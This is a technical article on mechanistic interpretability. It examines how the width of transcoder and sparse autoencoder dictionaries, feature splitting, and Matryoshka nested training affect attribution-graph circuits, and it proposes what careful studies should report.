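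Grouping does not always undo a change of basis (the set of units used to describe the model in the graph). If no single unit clearly corresponds to a concept, a method that groups units by their individual descriptions has nothing to put in that concept's group. The same could happen with a narrow dictionary whose features mix several concepts.

But neurons are part of the language model, whereas transcoder features are learned under a sparsity constraint, so a set of neurons isn't a narrow transcoder. Neurons aren't especially few either. Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 per layer, or 18,432 counting each sign separately, which is slightly more than the number of features in a 16K transcoder. The comparison therefore mostly shows the effect of changing the kind of unit, and gives little evidence about the effect of changing the number of units.

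Shabalin and Piotrowski compared attribution graphs built from transcoder features with graphs built from neurons and found a striking overlap. For many features, the neuron graph had a node in the same layer with similar connections, example texts and promoted tokens. These features should also be the easiest to match between transcoder widths.

### The same function at different widths

Shabalin and Piotrowski also report a case study that comes closer to testing width. Earlier research had found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that perform addition and write their results to a 16-dimensional subspace. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three transcoder dictionaries trained on that layer for features that write to the same subspace.

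| Transcoder | Width | Features that write to the subspace |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaScope, a public collection | 32,768 | 48 |
| LlamaScope | 131,072 | 87 |
| Their own | 262,144 | 50 |

This groups features by function, without using names or descriptions. Each dictionary has a group for the addition subspace, and its features respond with the same periods as the neurons, such as repeating every ten numbers. The group's size doesn't follow the dictionary's width, probably because the widest dictionary was trained with a different recipe. Of the two LlamaScope transcoders, the wider one is four times as wide and has 39 more features in the group.

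Shabalin and Piotrowski then removed the contributions of all 87 features, and the model's accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. Switching off the 28 neurons had reduced it to 23.6%, so the group captures most of the mechanism. Removing only the 63 features that closely match single neurons left accuracy at 75.2%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy far more than removing the 63, so the 24 seem to matter when the others are gone. If pruning removed such features from a group, the group's predicted effect could be much too small.

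The case study covers one layer and starts from a known mechanism, whereas attribution graphs are meant to help find unknown ones. Still, the study suggests that the features serving a function can remain a recognisable group at several widths, even when their number nearly doubles.

### An experiment across widths

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traced circuits in models of four sizes using two types of transcoder that differ in L0, and acknowledged that the differences between circuits could come from the transcoders instead of the models. To rule this out, it checked how often the replacement models made the same predictions as the originals. They agreed 98.7% of the time for the smallest model.

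This check is useful, but two replacement models can predict the right token through different features. Tracing one of the models with both types of transcoder would be a more direct test.

A proper test of whether grouping gives the same circuit at every width needs one model, one set of prompts and transcoders of at least three widths. The transcoders must all have the same L0, because Zhuo and colleagues found that having more active features raises the replacement score on its own. TopK transcoders make it easy to match L0.

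The test also needs a baseline, because dictionaries of the same width differ when they start from different random initialisations. The baseline should compare two such dictionaries, ideally at every width. In the transcoders of Shabalin and Piotrowski, the features that reappeared in a second training run accounted for 29.6% of activations at a width of 32K but only 13.7% at 1M. A baseline measured only at the narrowest width would therefore make the wide dictionaries look more sensitive to width than they are.

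The grouping has to be blind. The person or program that forms the groups should not know the prompt, the predicted output or which dictionary a feature comes from. There are several candidates:

- The pipeline of Patel and colleagues could run without the prompt and the predictions. It would then have no way to judge which distinctions matter for the prompt, so it would be worth running it both with and without them. If the graphs agree much better with the prompt, the extra agreement probably comes from expectations.
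- The distance of Cao and colleagues depends only on the contexts in which features fire, so it could compare features from different dictionaries directly. But it favours features of equal breadth. If a parent fires equally on three kinds of context at a distance of 1 from one another, and its child fires on only one of them, the distance between parent and child is already 0.67.
- Birardi and Paulo group features by fixed rules. The probe prompts come from the original prompt, so the method isn't fully blind, but it would treat every width the same way if all the dictionaries used the same probes.

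Agreement can be measured with a simple score. Let $s_i$ and $t_i$ be the shares of the output's input that come from group $i$ at the two widths, with zero for a group that has no counterpart and the error nodes as a group of their own. The score is

$$A=\sum_i \min(s_i,t_i),$$

which is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the graphs have nothing in common. In the toy graph, grouping before pruning gives a score of 1. Pruning first, with everything removed counted as error, gives only 0.75. The children's group contributes 0.48 and the error contributes 0.27 (its share is 0.40 in the narrow graph and 0.27 in the wide one), while Q contributes nothing because the narrow graph leaves it out. The same formula works for the inputs of each group, so it can also compare edges further from the output. For interventions, researchers would suppress each group and its counterpart in the original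 model and compare the changes in the logits.

Tracing 100 prompts at three widths, with two training runs at each width, would give 600 graphs. Grouping all their features with the pipeline would cost about $540 at 90 cents per graph, far less than training the dictionaries. Grouping some of the graphs twice would show how much disagreement comes from the language model that forms the groups.

Suppose the score is 0.9 for the same graph grouped twice and 0.7 for two dictionaries of equal width. If it is also about 0.7 for dictionaries of different widths, the differences come from retraining, not from width. If it is 0.5 between widths, grouping does not remove the effect of width. The answer may well depend on the kind of prompt. Two-hop questions have an intermediate step that is easy to name, so they would probably score higher than addition, where the pipeline had trouble finding the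 mechanism even at one width.

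## Dictionaries trained to hold coarse and fine features together

Supernodes put a broad feature back together after training has split it. The alternative is to train a dictionary that keeps both the broad feature and its narrower children. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, introduces a training loss for this purpose.

### The nested loss

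Researchers choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where $m_n$ is the full width. The first $m_i$ features in the dictionary form a prefix, and each prefix has to reconstruct the input without the features that come after it. With $f_j$ for the activation of feature $j$ and $d_j$ for its decoder direction, the loss is

$$L(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\lVert x-b_{dec}-\sum_{j\le m_i} f_j(x)\,d_j\Big\rVert^2+\alpha L_{aux}.$$

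The last term is a standard addition that helps revive dead features. The encoder runs only once, so a feature has the same activation in every prefix. A parent feature in the first prefix therefore can't be active in the small reconstruction and inactive in the large one.

In the earlier worked example, the input is $p+q_1$ half the time and $p+q_2$ the other half, where $p$ has length 1 and the $q$ parts have length 0.5. Suppose a dictionary has three features, with prefixes of sizes 1 and 3, and a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$ for each active feature.

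| Features, in order | Error of the first alone | Error of all three | L0 | Ordinary loss | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split: $p+q_1$, $p+q_2$, one unused | 0.625 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.725 |
| Absorbed: $p$ (silent on $p+q_1$), $p+q_1$, $q_2$ | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Parent and children: $p$, $q_1$, $q_2$ | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Blurred parent: $p+\tfrac12(q_1+q_2)$, $\tfrac12(q_1-q_2)$, $\tfrac12(q_2-q_1)$ | 0.125 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.325 |

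The ordinary loss is again lowest for the split. Under the nested loss, the first prefix outputs nothing when the parent is inactive, which raises the loss by far more than the saved penalty lowers it. Splitting still saves some penalty, though, and it has the lowest nested loss again once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5.

The best dictionary in the table doesn't contain the true parent $p$. Its first feature writes half of $q_1$ and half of $q_2$ along with $p$. This is the hedging that narrow dictionaries show, and the child features then correct it. In an attribution graph, these corrections would appear as edges that cancel. On the input $p+q_1$, a target that reads the $q_2$ direction gets +0.25 from the parent and −0.25 from the child, although the input contains no $q_2$. Normalisation uses absolute values, so it would count both edges.

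The release post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* warns that hedging may distort the most frequent features in such dictionaries. One example feature, from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, fires roughly on prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, but very noisily.

### Effects on absorption and reconstruction

Bussmann and colleagues first looked at a four-layer model trained on children's stories. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 features had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000 features, the female-words feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 features also had separate features for the two names, but its female-words feature still fired on both.

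They then trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features as well as the full dictionary. The baseline was BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens. At an L0 of 40, the two designs compare as follows.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
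| Features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

For anyone who wants stable features, a tenfold drop in absorption is worth losing two points of explained variance. The language model's loss when run on the reconstructions was also about the same for both designs, especially at higher L0. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer.

The absorption and splitting results again come only from the first-letter task. On small models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers know which features to expect, Matryoshka autoencoders did no better than the other designs, and slightly worse at high L0. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also assumes that nested training leaves some redundancy between features.

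### Breaking fine features into coarse parts

A meta-SAE is a second sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of an existing one, to find coarser features (meta-features) within its fine ones. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 features on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder. It describes each direction as a combination of about four meta-features.

The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, breaks down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E, among others. To test such decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick the feature out of five. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is a fairly easy test, because the other four options were random features.

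The meta-features resemble the features of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-feature's direction with the closest feature direction from an ordinary autoencoder and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This supports their view that many fine features are combinations of coarser ones.

The same decomposition could be useful in attribution graphs. Suppose the meta-SAE writes a PLT feature's decoder as $d_i=\sum_j c_{ij}u_j+r_i$, where the $u_j$ are the meta-features' directions and $r_i$ is the remainder. The edge from feature $i$ to a target $t$ then divides into

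$$A_{i\to t}=\sum_j c_{ij}\,a_i\,u_j^{T}J\,W_{enc,t}+a_i\,r_i^{T}J\,W_{enc,t}.$$

An analyst could use a meta-SAE to separate the "starts with S" part of the "short" feature's effect from the part about the word itself, without a probe for the letter. For a CLT, the meta-SAE would have to cover all of a feature's decoder vectors together.

This decomposition has three problems. First, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, which leaves a large remainder. Second, it decomposes only what a feature writes. Incoming edges depend on the encoder, so they aren't split, and the graph can't show whether the scientist part or the capital E part made the Einstein feature fire. Third, a meta-SAE of a different width could give different parts.

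Meta-SAEs can also measure how much a dictionary's features overlap. Bussmann and colleagues trained them on the decoders of BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, with a quarter as many meta-features as features. For the widest dictionaries, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the decoder variance for BatchTopK and 42% for Matryoshka. This share rose with width for BatchTopK but stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka, so the nested loss seems to prevent much of the overlap that extra width otherwise brings.

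*MetaSAEs* (2026) turns this measure into a training penalty. A small meta-SAE trains alongside the main autoencoder, which is penalized when its decoder directions are easy to rebuild from the meta-features. On GPT-2 Large, the penalty lowered the average correlation between features by 7.5%. Running the language model on the reconstructions raised its loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an autoencoder trained without the penalty. The gain is small, and the method reduces overlap between features without organizing them into coarse and fine levels.

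### Nested transcoders

The nested loss carries over to transcoders if the target is the MLP's output instead of its input. Tang, Sinha and Liu (2025), in *How does My Model Fail?*, trained Matryoshka transcoders this way, though on an image classifier that detects physical errors such as hands with six fingers. Their prefixes ranged from 128 to 2,048 features. Features for which at least 95% of the activating images contained errors made up 16.0% of the Matryoshka transcoder's features and 12.7% of an ordinary transcoder's. The study did not measure absorption or build attribution graphs, so it provides little evidence about circuits.

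McDougall and colleagues also used a version of the nested loss for all the single-layer dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, including the transcoders. In the residual-stream autoencoders for Gemma 3 1B, features near the start of the dictionary fired much more often than later ones, as expected, although the order was not strict. Google DeepMind presents the technique as a way to find more useful concepts, but McDougall and colleagues list whether Matryoshka autoencoders help with feature splitting as an open problem.

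The nested loss probably makes the wide transcoders in the public Gemma Scope 2 release split broad features less than ordinary ones would. Comparing its 16K and 256K PLTs could therefore make circuits look more stable across widths than they are with other transcoders. Nested training may also partly explain why neuron features seldom split in the 262K transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined.

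McDougall and colleagues also used prefixes to build their CLTs. Training a CLT from scratch is expensive, so they started it from features of the single-layer transcoders:

1. Go through the layers from first to last and take a prefix of features from each layer's dictionary.
2. For each chosen feature, find the most similar features in later layers by comparing its decoder with their encoders, and exclude them.
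3. Train the combined dictionary, starting with a high L0 target and lowering it over 50,000 steps.

Without the second step, the CLT started with near-copies of the same concept in several layers. McDougall and colleagues built attribution graphs for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N" and found that CLTs needed fewer nodes than PLTs to reach the same share of influence. These graphs do not compare prefixes.

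### Attribution graphs from prefixes (a derivation)

Nobody seems to have published attribution graphs built from successive prefixes of one transcoder. Such graphs would avoid most of the problems that make transcoders of different widths hard to compare.

Suppose an analyst traces a prompt with a nested PLT, once with the first $m_1$ features of each layer and once with the first $m_2$. If the activations come from the full dictionary both times, every feature node in the smaller graph is also in the larger one. By the edge formula, shared edges have identical weights. The analyst doesn't need to match features by cosine similarity, and there is no second training run to add noise.

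Only the error nodes change. At each layer and token position, the error of the smaller prefix equals the error of the larger one plus whatever the added features write:

$$e_{m_1}=e_{m_2}+\sum_{j=m_1+1}^{m_2} a_j d_j.$$

Suppose a target gets +6 from a parent feature and +4 from an error node in the smaller graph. In the larger graph, it might get +6 from the parent, +3 and −1 from two new features, and +2 from the error node. The total is 10 in both cases. If one of the new features is "Texas", the larger graph also shows what activated it, so the analyst can see steps that were part of the error nodes in the smaller graph.

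Influence still shifts, because the absolute values of the edges now sum to 12 and the parent's share falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Pruning could therefore drop nodes that the smaller graph kept. The analyst would have to compare the graphs both before and after pruning.

### What prefixes can't show

Every feature in a prefix also belongs to all larger prefixes, so comparing prefix graphs can't show a parent disappearing. The comparison measures what extra detail adds to a circuit, not what happens when someone trains an ordinary transcoder with more features. Agreement between prefixes would not be evidence that circuits from ordinary transcoders agree.

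L0 also rises with the size of the prefix. In a Matryoshka autoencoder with 36,864 features, Bussmann and colleagues found an L0 of about 22 for the first 2,304 features and 32 for all of them. The 16-fold increase in width therefore gives about 45% more nodes before pruning, and a fair comparison of circuits at the two widths has to account for this increase.

A prefix also differs from a dictionary trained separately at the same width. Bussmann and colleagues compared the five prefixes of this autoencoder with five BatchTopK autoencoders of the same widths and L0, and the separately trained ones explained more variance. Larger prefixes influence the early features during training, since those features take part in every reconstruction. Blocking this influence reduced absorption at low L0 but made the dictionary worse on several other tests.

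The levels depend on the prefix sizes the researcher picks. With three prefixes instead of five, the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions better, but absorption was worse. With ten, absorption was slightly better, but the reconstructions and the interpretability scores were much worse. Giving the larger prefixes more weight in the loss also brought back some absorption. A feature is in the first prefix because having it there lowers the error, which tends to favor common concepts. A different cutoff would admit different concepts, so a coarse graph from the first 2,048 features doesn't show the model's own basic units.

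Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing random prefix sizes for each training batch, which makes the results depend less on particular cutoffs. The results were similar or slightly worse. With a transcoder trained this way, an analyst could cut the dictionary at any point. Gemma Scope 2's prefix sizes aren't public, so a cut after its first 16,384 features could fall in the middle of a level.

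Even so, it would be informative to compare three graphs of the same prompt, built from the full 262K PLTs, the first 16,384 features per layer of those PLTs, and the separately trained 16K PLTs. The difference between the first two would show the effect of the added features. The difference between the last two would show the effect of training a new dictionary at 16K, which combines random variation with the influence of the larger levels. If the second difference were much larger than the first, most of the apparent effect of width would come from training separate dictionaries.

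## Which conclusions depend on the chosen width

Nobody seems to have compared grouped circuits for the same prompts across widths, so the main way to judge which claims could fail at a different width is to work out arithmetically how feature splitting would change a circuit. The table lists five common kinds of claim, starting with the one that width should affect least.

| Claim | Example | What another width could change |
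|---|---|---|
| One concept supports another | "Digital" supports "say DAG" | the strength of the support, rarely its sign |
| An intermediate step exists | a model represents "accountant" before it writes "an" | whether the graph contains the step |
| A path has a given number of steps or branches | addition runs along three parallel paths | the number |
| One feature represents a concept | a single feature promotes A as the second letter | how many features there are, and how general each one is |
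| Two prompts, languages or tasks share a fraction of their features | a third of the features on an English question also fire on its French version | the fraction, in either direction |

### Support between concepts

A claim of support is the safest because the children's edges to a target add up to roughly the parent's edge.

In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features for Jordan excite a group of basketball features, which promote "basketball" and work against "football". Suppressing the basketball group in the original model had a large effect on the answer. At another width, the support for "basketball" would very likely remain. The opposition to "football" is less certain to remain, because a narrow dictionary might have one feature for all ball sports, which would promote both words.

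The size of the support is also uncertain. A figure such as "40% of the input" comes from normalised absolute values, so it changes when child features have edges with opposite signs or when influence moves from error nodes to features.

### Intermediate steps

Hanna and Ameisen asked whether Qwen3 models plan a word before they write it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14B model continues with "an", which fits the expected word "accountant". The model's graph contains "accountant" features that excite features for saying "a" or "an".

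To test this path, Hanna and Ameisen used a program to search each graph for planning features. A feature counted if it was active on the last token and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten strongest example texts. Switching these features off made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases that the models had got wrong, while multiplying random features didn't help. When they froze all other features, the effects were much weaker, and amplification hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore passes through later features, as the two-step path predicts.

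The evidence from the interventions doesn't depend much on the transcoder's width, because they changed the original model's activations. But a narrower dictionary might have a feature for office jobs in general instead of one for accountants. If fewer than five of that feature's ten strongest texts mentioned accountants, the search could miss the feature, and an analyst might conclude that the model doesn't plan.

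A claim that a step exists can still hold at a different dictionary width, but a claim that no such step exists is much weaker. Widening the dictionary doesn't always help, because a wide cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can learn shortcuts that skip real steps.

If two models have different numbers of planning features, the difference could partly reflect how finely each dictionary divides the same concept. Comparisons within one model avoid this problem because the dictionary is the same. For example, Hanna and Ameisen found that the mid-sized models had far fewer planning features active when they failed on "an" examples than when they succeeded.

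### Steps and parallel branches

The number of steps in a path depends on the dictionary's design and on which intermediate features it contains. The gap between CLT and PLT path lengths at equal width shows how much path length can change while the language model stays the same.

Parallel branches are harder to judge. In the Jordan graph, one path starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and another at Jordan's name. Suppressing the features on either path changed the answer a lot but changed the features on the other path much less. Ameisen and colleagues take this as confirmation that the paths run in parallel. It does show that neither path mainly feeds the other, but two children of one split feature could produce the same result, since features in the same layer have no edges between them.

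Addition is stronger evidence because its paths control different parts of the answer. On "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and two for the approximate size of the sum, one more precise than the other. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path collapsed and the size paths stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, with only the last digit wrong. Suppressing the low-precision features for the two numbers disrupted the low-precision path but not the last-digit path.

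The separation between the last-digit and size paths should hold at other widths, because two features split from a single one would be unlikely to cause such different errors. The count of three paths is less certain because it depends on how the analysts divided the size features by precision. A dictionary with coarser features might show only one size path.

### Single features

Splitting most directly changes the number of features per concept. In the acronym graph, "say _A" has one feature and "say D_" has six, but the model probably does not treat the letter A as a simpler concept than the letter D. The twelve "during" prompts had no feature in common, which shows that even a well-chosen label can fit only part of a concept.

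Ameisen and colleagues note that a smaller CLT might give features at a more useful level of generality but would capture less of the computation. In their tests, language models rated features as more interpretable as dictionary size increased. Features in a wide dictionary therefore tend to be easier to describe but narrower, so an analyst who monitors one feature to detect a concept may miss most of the concept's occurrences.

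### Shared features

Splitting can change the measured overlap between two prompts a great deal, even when the language model stays the same. The test prompts of Ameisen and colleagues include the Jordan sentence and its French version, "Fait: Michael Jordan joue au". Suppose each prompt activates ten features, five of which are shared. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number active on either prompt, is then 5/15 = 0.33. If two of the shared features each split into an English child and a French child, the index drops to 3/17 = 0.18. If one shared feature splits into two children that both fire on both prompts, it rises to 6/16 = 0.38.

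Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how width affects a related number. They measured how consistently a model uses the same units across 1,000 examples of one task. For each example $i$, the circuit $C_i$ contains the top 10% of units by estimated effect on the answer. The task circuit $S_P$ contains the units that appear in at least a share $P$ of these circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

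$$\mathrm{Reuse@}P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

They applied this measure to Gemma 2 2B with residual-stream sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope, which have 16,000 features per layer. With $P$ at 50%, reuse was 41% for addition, 29% for copying colours from a passage and 22% for naming the indirect object in sentences like the one about Mary and John. It was 2% to 5% for the other three tasks. The average over all six was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for MLP neurons. Reuse of whole attention heads and MLPs was at least 91% on every task.

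Splitting should lower reuse. Suppose each example's circuit has ten features and four of them appear in every circuit, so reuse is 40%. If one of the four splits into three children that each fire on a third of the examples, no child reaches the 50% threshold, and reuse falls to 30%. If it instead splits into two children that fire on 60% and 40% of the examples, the 60% child stays in the task circuit and reuse falls only to 36%.

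To check for this, Li and Subramani repeated the measurement with autoencoders of 65,000 features per layer on the three tasks with the highest reuse. Reuse stayed the same for colour copying and indirect objects and fell slightly for addition. It remained higher than neuron reuse on all three tasks, although the wider autoencoders have about seven times as many features as the model has neurons.

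This is good evidence that a fourfold change in width need not change this kind of number much, but it may not carry over to circuit tracing. The study used autoencoders rather than transcoders, and its measure ignores edges. Li and Subramani chose 16K autoencoders with an L0 close to 100 but give no L0 for the 65K ones. The three tasks also use fixed templates, so child features that split by wording would fire on all the examples or on none. Reuse fell only on addition, the task whose features could most easily split by the numbers involved.

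Stable reuse can also come from features that matter little. On the indirect-object task, switching off all 256 features in the 16K task circuit left the model's accuracy at 100%, but switching off each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the template, while the features that identify the name vary by example.

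The method used to find circuits can matter more than width did here. Li and Subramani found circuits of attention heads and MLPs using two methods for estimating a unit's effect. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an index of 0.56. Comparing shared fractions between two studies is therefore unreliable unless both use the same method and similar dictionaries.

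### Comparing models through different transcoders

Chatbots with memory extract facts from conversations (write), decide whether to change what they have stored (manage) and use the stored facts to answer questions (read). *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* traced circuits for these operations in Qwen3 models of four sizes and compared the 30 features that recurred most in each.

With 30 features on each side, the Jaccard index of 0.132 between write and read in the 0.6B model corresponds to 7 shared features, and the index of 0.091 in the 14B model corresponds to 5. For write and manage, the indices were 0.071 and 0, or 4 shared features and none. The study reports that the gap between the two overlaps widens with model size, but it grows only from three features to five, so splitting or merging a couple of features could remove the trend.

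The study's main finding is that even the 0.6B model has a circuit for managing memories, while circuits for writing and reading appear only at 4B. The test compared switching off an operation's ten most recurrent features with switching off ten random features from the same layers. In the 0.6B model, the two effects on the probability of the expected token differed by 0.259 for manage, but by 0.004 for write and 0.012 for read, both indistinguishable from zero.

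All the transcoders have 163,840 features per layer, which is 160 per residual stream dimension in the 0.6B model but only 32 in the 14B model. The transcoders for the smallest and largest models also have a lower L0 than the other two. To rule out these differences as confounds, the study relies on the agreement check described earlier, which covered 50 prompts per operation at each model size. The replacement model's top token matched the original's on at least 97.3% of prompts.

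This check rules out transcoders so poor that they lose the information behind these predictions. It is weaker evidence of transcoder quality in general, because agreement depends on the choice of prompts. The 18-layer model's CLT reached only 50% agreement on prompts where the model's own prediction was uncertain. The next token may be easier to predict in the memory prompts, which end partway through a fixed output format.

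The check also can't show how many features contribute to the effect. If a wide dictionary has split the features for writing, different examples activate different split features, and the ten most recurrent features account for little of the effect in any one example. This is most likely in the 0.6B model, whose dictionary is the widest relative to its size. A limit of ten features can be too low. In the 8B model, the effect for write rose from 0.224 with 10 features to 0.358 with 100. The study varied the limit for the three larger models but not for the 0.6B model.

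Other results support the study's conclusion. Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters gave the same order with transcoders from Gemma Scope 2. In the 0.6B Qwen3 model, switching off the features that hold 80% of the attribution for write and read lowered the share of facts recalled only from 54.0% to 53.6%. But this test isn't very sensitive, since the same ablation lowered recall only from 83.8% to 79.4% in the 4B model, which has clear circuits. Tracing the 0.6B model with a narrower dictionary would be more informative than the agreement score.

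### Faithfulness at different widths

The perturbation experiments of Ameisen and colleagues on the 18-layer model are the most direct test of width in circuit tracing. The researchers perturbed one token position by pushing along a feature's encoder direction, pushing in a random direction, or changing a feature in an earlier layer, which they consider the most realistic of the three.

With the 10-million-feature CLT, the responses of the original model and the local replacement model had a cosine similarity of about 60% to 80% one layer later. For changes to earlier features, the similarity was slightly lower in the largest dictionaries than in smaller ones. Errors in the size of the response compounded much more severely over further layers than errors in its direction, and they were worse in larger dictionaries. In the largest PLTs, the errors grew slightly faster after several layers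 than in the CLTs.

Over the same range of widths, reconstruction error fell and replacement scores rose. Both results can be true because reconstruction error measures how accurate the output is on ordinary text, while the perturbation test measures how the output changes when the input is perturbed.

In the worked example, splitting a feature lowers reconstruction error but makes the dictionary worse at predicting how the MLP's output responds to a change in input. Suppose the MLP writes $p+q_1$, where the strength of $p$ follows an input signal and $q_1$ depends only on the context. If the signal gets stronger, the true output changes along $p$ alone. A feature can only scale its own decoder direction, so the split feature's output changes along $p+q_1$, which has a cosine of 0.89 with $p$. The broad feature's output changes along $p+\tfrac12(q_1+q_2)$, which has a cosine of 0.94 with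 $p$. The broad feature therefore predicts the direction of the response better, although its reconstruction error is 0.125 and the split feature's is 0.

Larger dictionaries may do worse for other reasons. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arise because the local replacement model freezes the normalisation denominators, but this would affect every width, so it doesn't explain the difference by itself. L0 is an unlikely cause because it hardly changed with width in this model. The test also changes with width, because the researchers perturb earlier features from the dictionary under test, and a wide dictionary has narrower features.

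A wide dictionary leaves less of the graph in error nodes, but its predictions about effects many layers away are no more reliable and may be slightly less so. The drop in cosine similarity is too mild to justify preferring narrow dictionaries, but it is a reason to test long paths on the original model.

### What interventions can settle

The usual method of intervention, constrained patching, works as follows:

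1. Choose a group of features, a factor by which to multiply their activations, and a range of layers.
2. Compute what the MLPs in that range would output with the changed activations.
3. Fix the MLP outputs in the range at these values, with attention patterns frozen.
4. Let the later layers respond, and measure the change in other features and in the output.

Such an experiment can show that a group of features affects the answer and that the effect passes through a later group. It can't show that the group is the right unit, because a parent feature could have the same effect as its children combined.

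Direct edges are almost certain to pass the experiment. An edge from feature A to feature B is a fixed linear effect, so changing A must change B's input by nearly the predicted amount. If the range of layers ends where B reads, the result is guaranteed. The experiment therefore tests only what happens after B, such as the effect on a further feature C and on the output. Two dictionaries of different widths could have different direct edges, and experiments would confirm both sets. The experiment is also lenient because Ameisen and colleagues usually try several ranges and use the one with the largest effect.

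The multiplier needed to change a model's output by steering a group of features depends partly on the group's size. Flipping the sign of the six "say D_" features changed the acronym model's output, but flipping the single "say _A" feature had only a minor effect. Multiplying the "say _A" activation by −5 had a larger effect. The difference between the groups comes partly from the number of features and partly from "say _A" acting on the output through "say DA_".

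In the earlier example, a parent feature with an edge of 6 splits into children with edges of 2.8, 2.0 and 1.2. Flipping the parent changes the output by −12, and so does flipping all three children. If pruning has removed the weakest child, flipping the remaining two changes the output by only −9.6. An analyst who uses the same factor at both widths could mistake this smaller change for a difference between the circuits. Matching the size of the change in the model's activations is safer.

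TopK dictionaries add another complication because features compete for a fixed number of places. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* showed that switching off one feature usually changes which features the next layer selects. Even reducing one feature's activation by 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases, and quadrupling the activation did so in 95% to 99%.

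When a feature enters a TopK selection, its activation jumps from zero to about the level of the weakest selected feature. Features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations, versus 5% in a comparable ReLU autoencoder, where features can rise gradually from zero. The features that entered or left the TopK selection also wrote a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the model's own activations, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. So when a feature appears or disappears after an ablation, the cause may be the selection rule rather than a step in the model.

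These public autoencoders all have 32,768 features, so the study doesn't show whether width makes the problem better or worse. But TopK is the easiest way to hold L0 constant across widths, so a study comparing circuits at different widths would probably have the same problem.

### What a careful study should report

Even two studies that use the same transcoders can produce graphs of different sizes. Hanna and Ameisen cap their Qwen3 graphs at 7,500 feature nodes and keep edges that carry 98% of the influence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* traces the same models with the same transcoders but uses a cap of 4,096 nodes and an edge threshold of 95%. A reader can only interpret the number of nodes or the share of common features in a graph if the study reports these details:

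- The width per layer, the total width and the number of alive features, with the size of the text sample behind the count.
- The L0 on the prompts of the study itself, which can differ from the average on training text.
- The node cap, the pruning thresholds for nodes and edges, and whether any prompt reached the cap.
- Whether grouping came before or after pruning, what the person or program that formed the groups knew about the prompt, and how many features each group contains.
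- For interventions, the factor, the range of layers and how the researchers chose them.
- The main result at a second width with a similar L0, and ideally from a second training run at one of the two widths.

Adding a second width takes the most work, and for many models only one set of transcoders is public. A study with only one set can still make its claims about groups of features instead of single features and test them by measuring effects on the output. Where two widths exist, as for the Gemma 3 models, the extra work depends on the claim. If the claim is that one concept supports another, repeating the key intervention at the second width may be enough. If the claim is a number of branches or a share of common features, the study should report the figure at both widths, because the difference is the simplest estimate of how much the figure depends on the dictionary.
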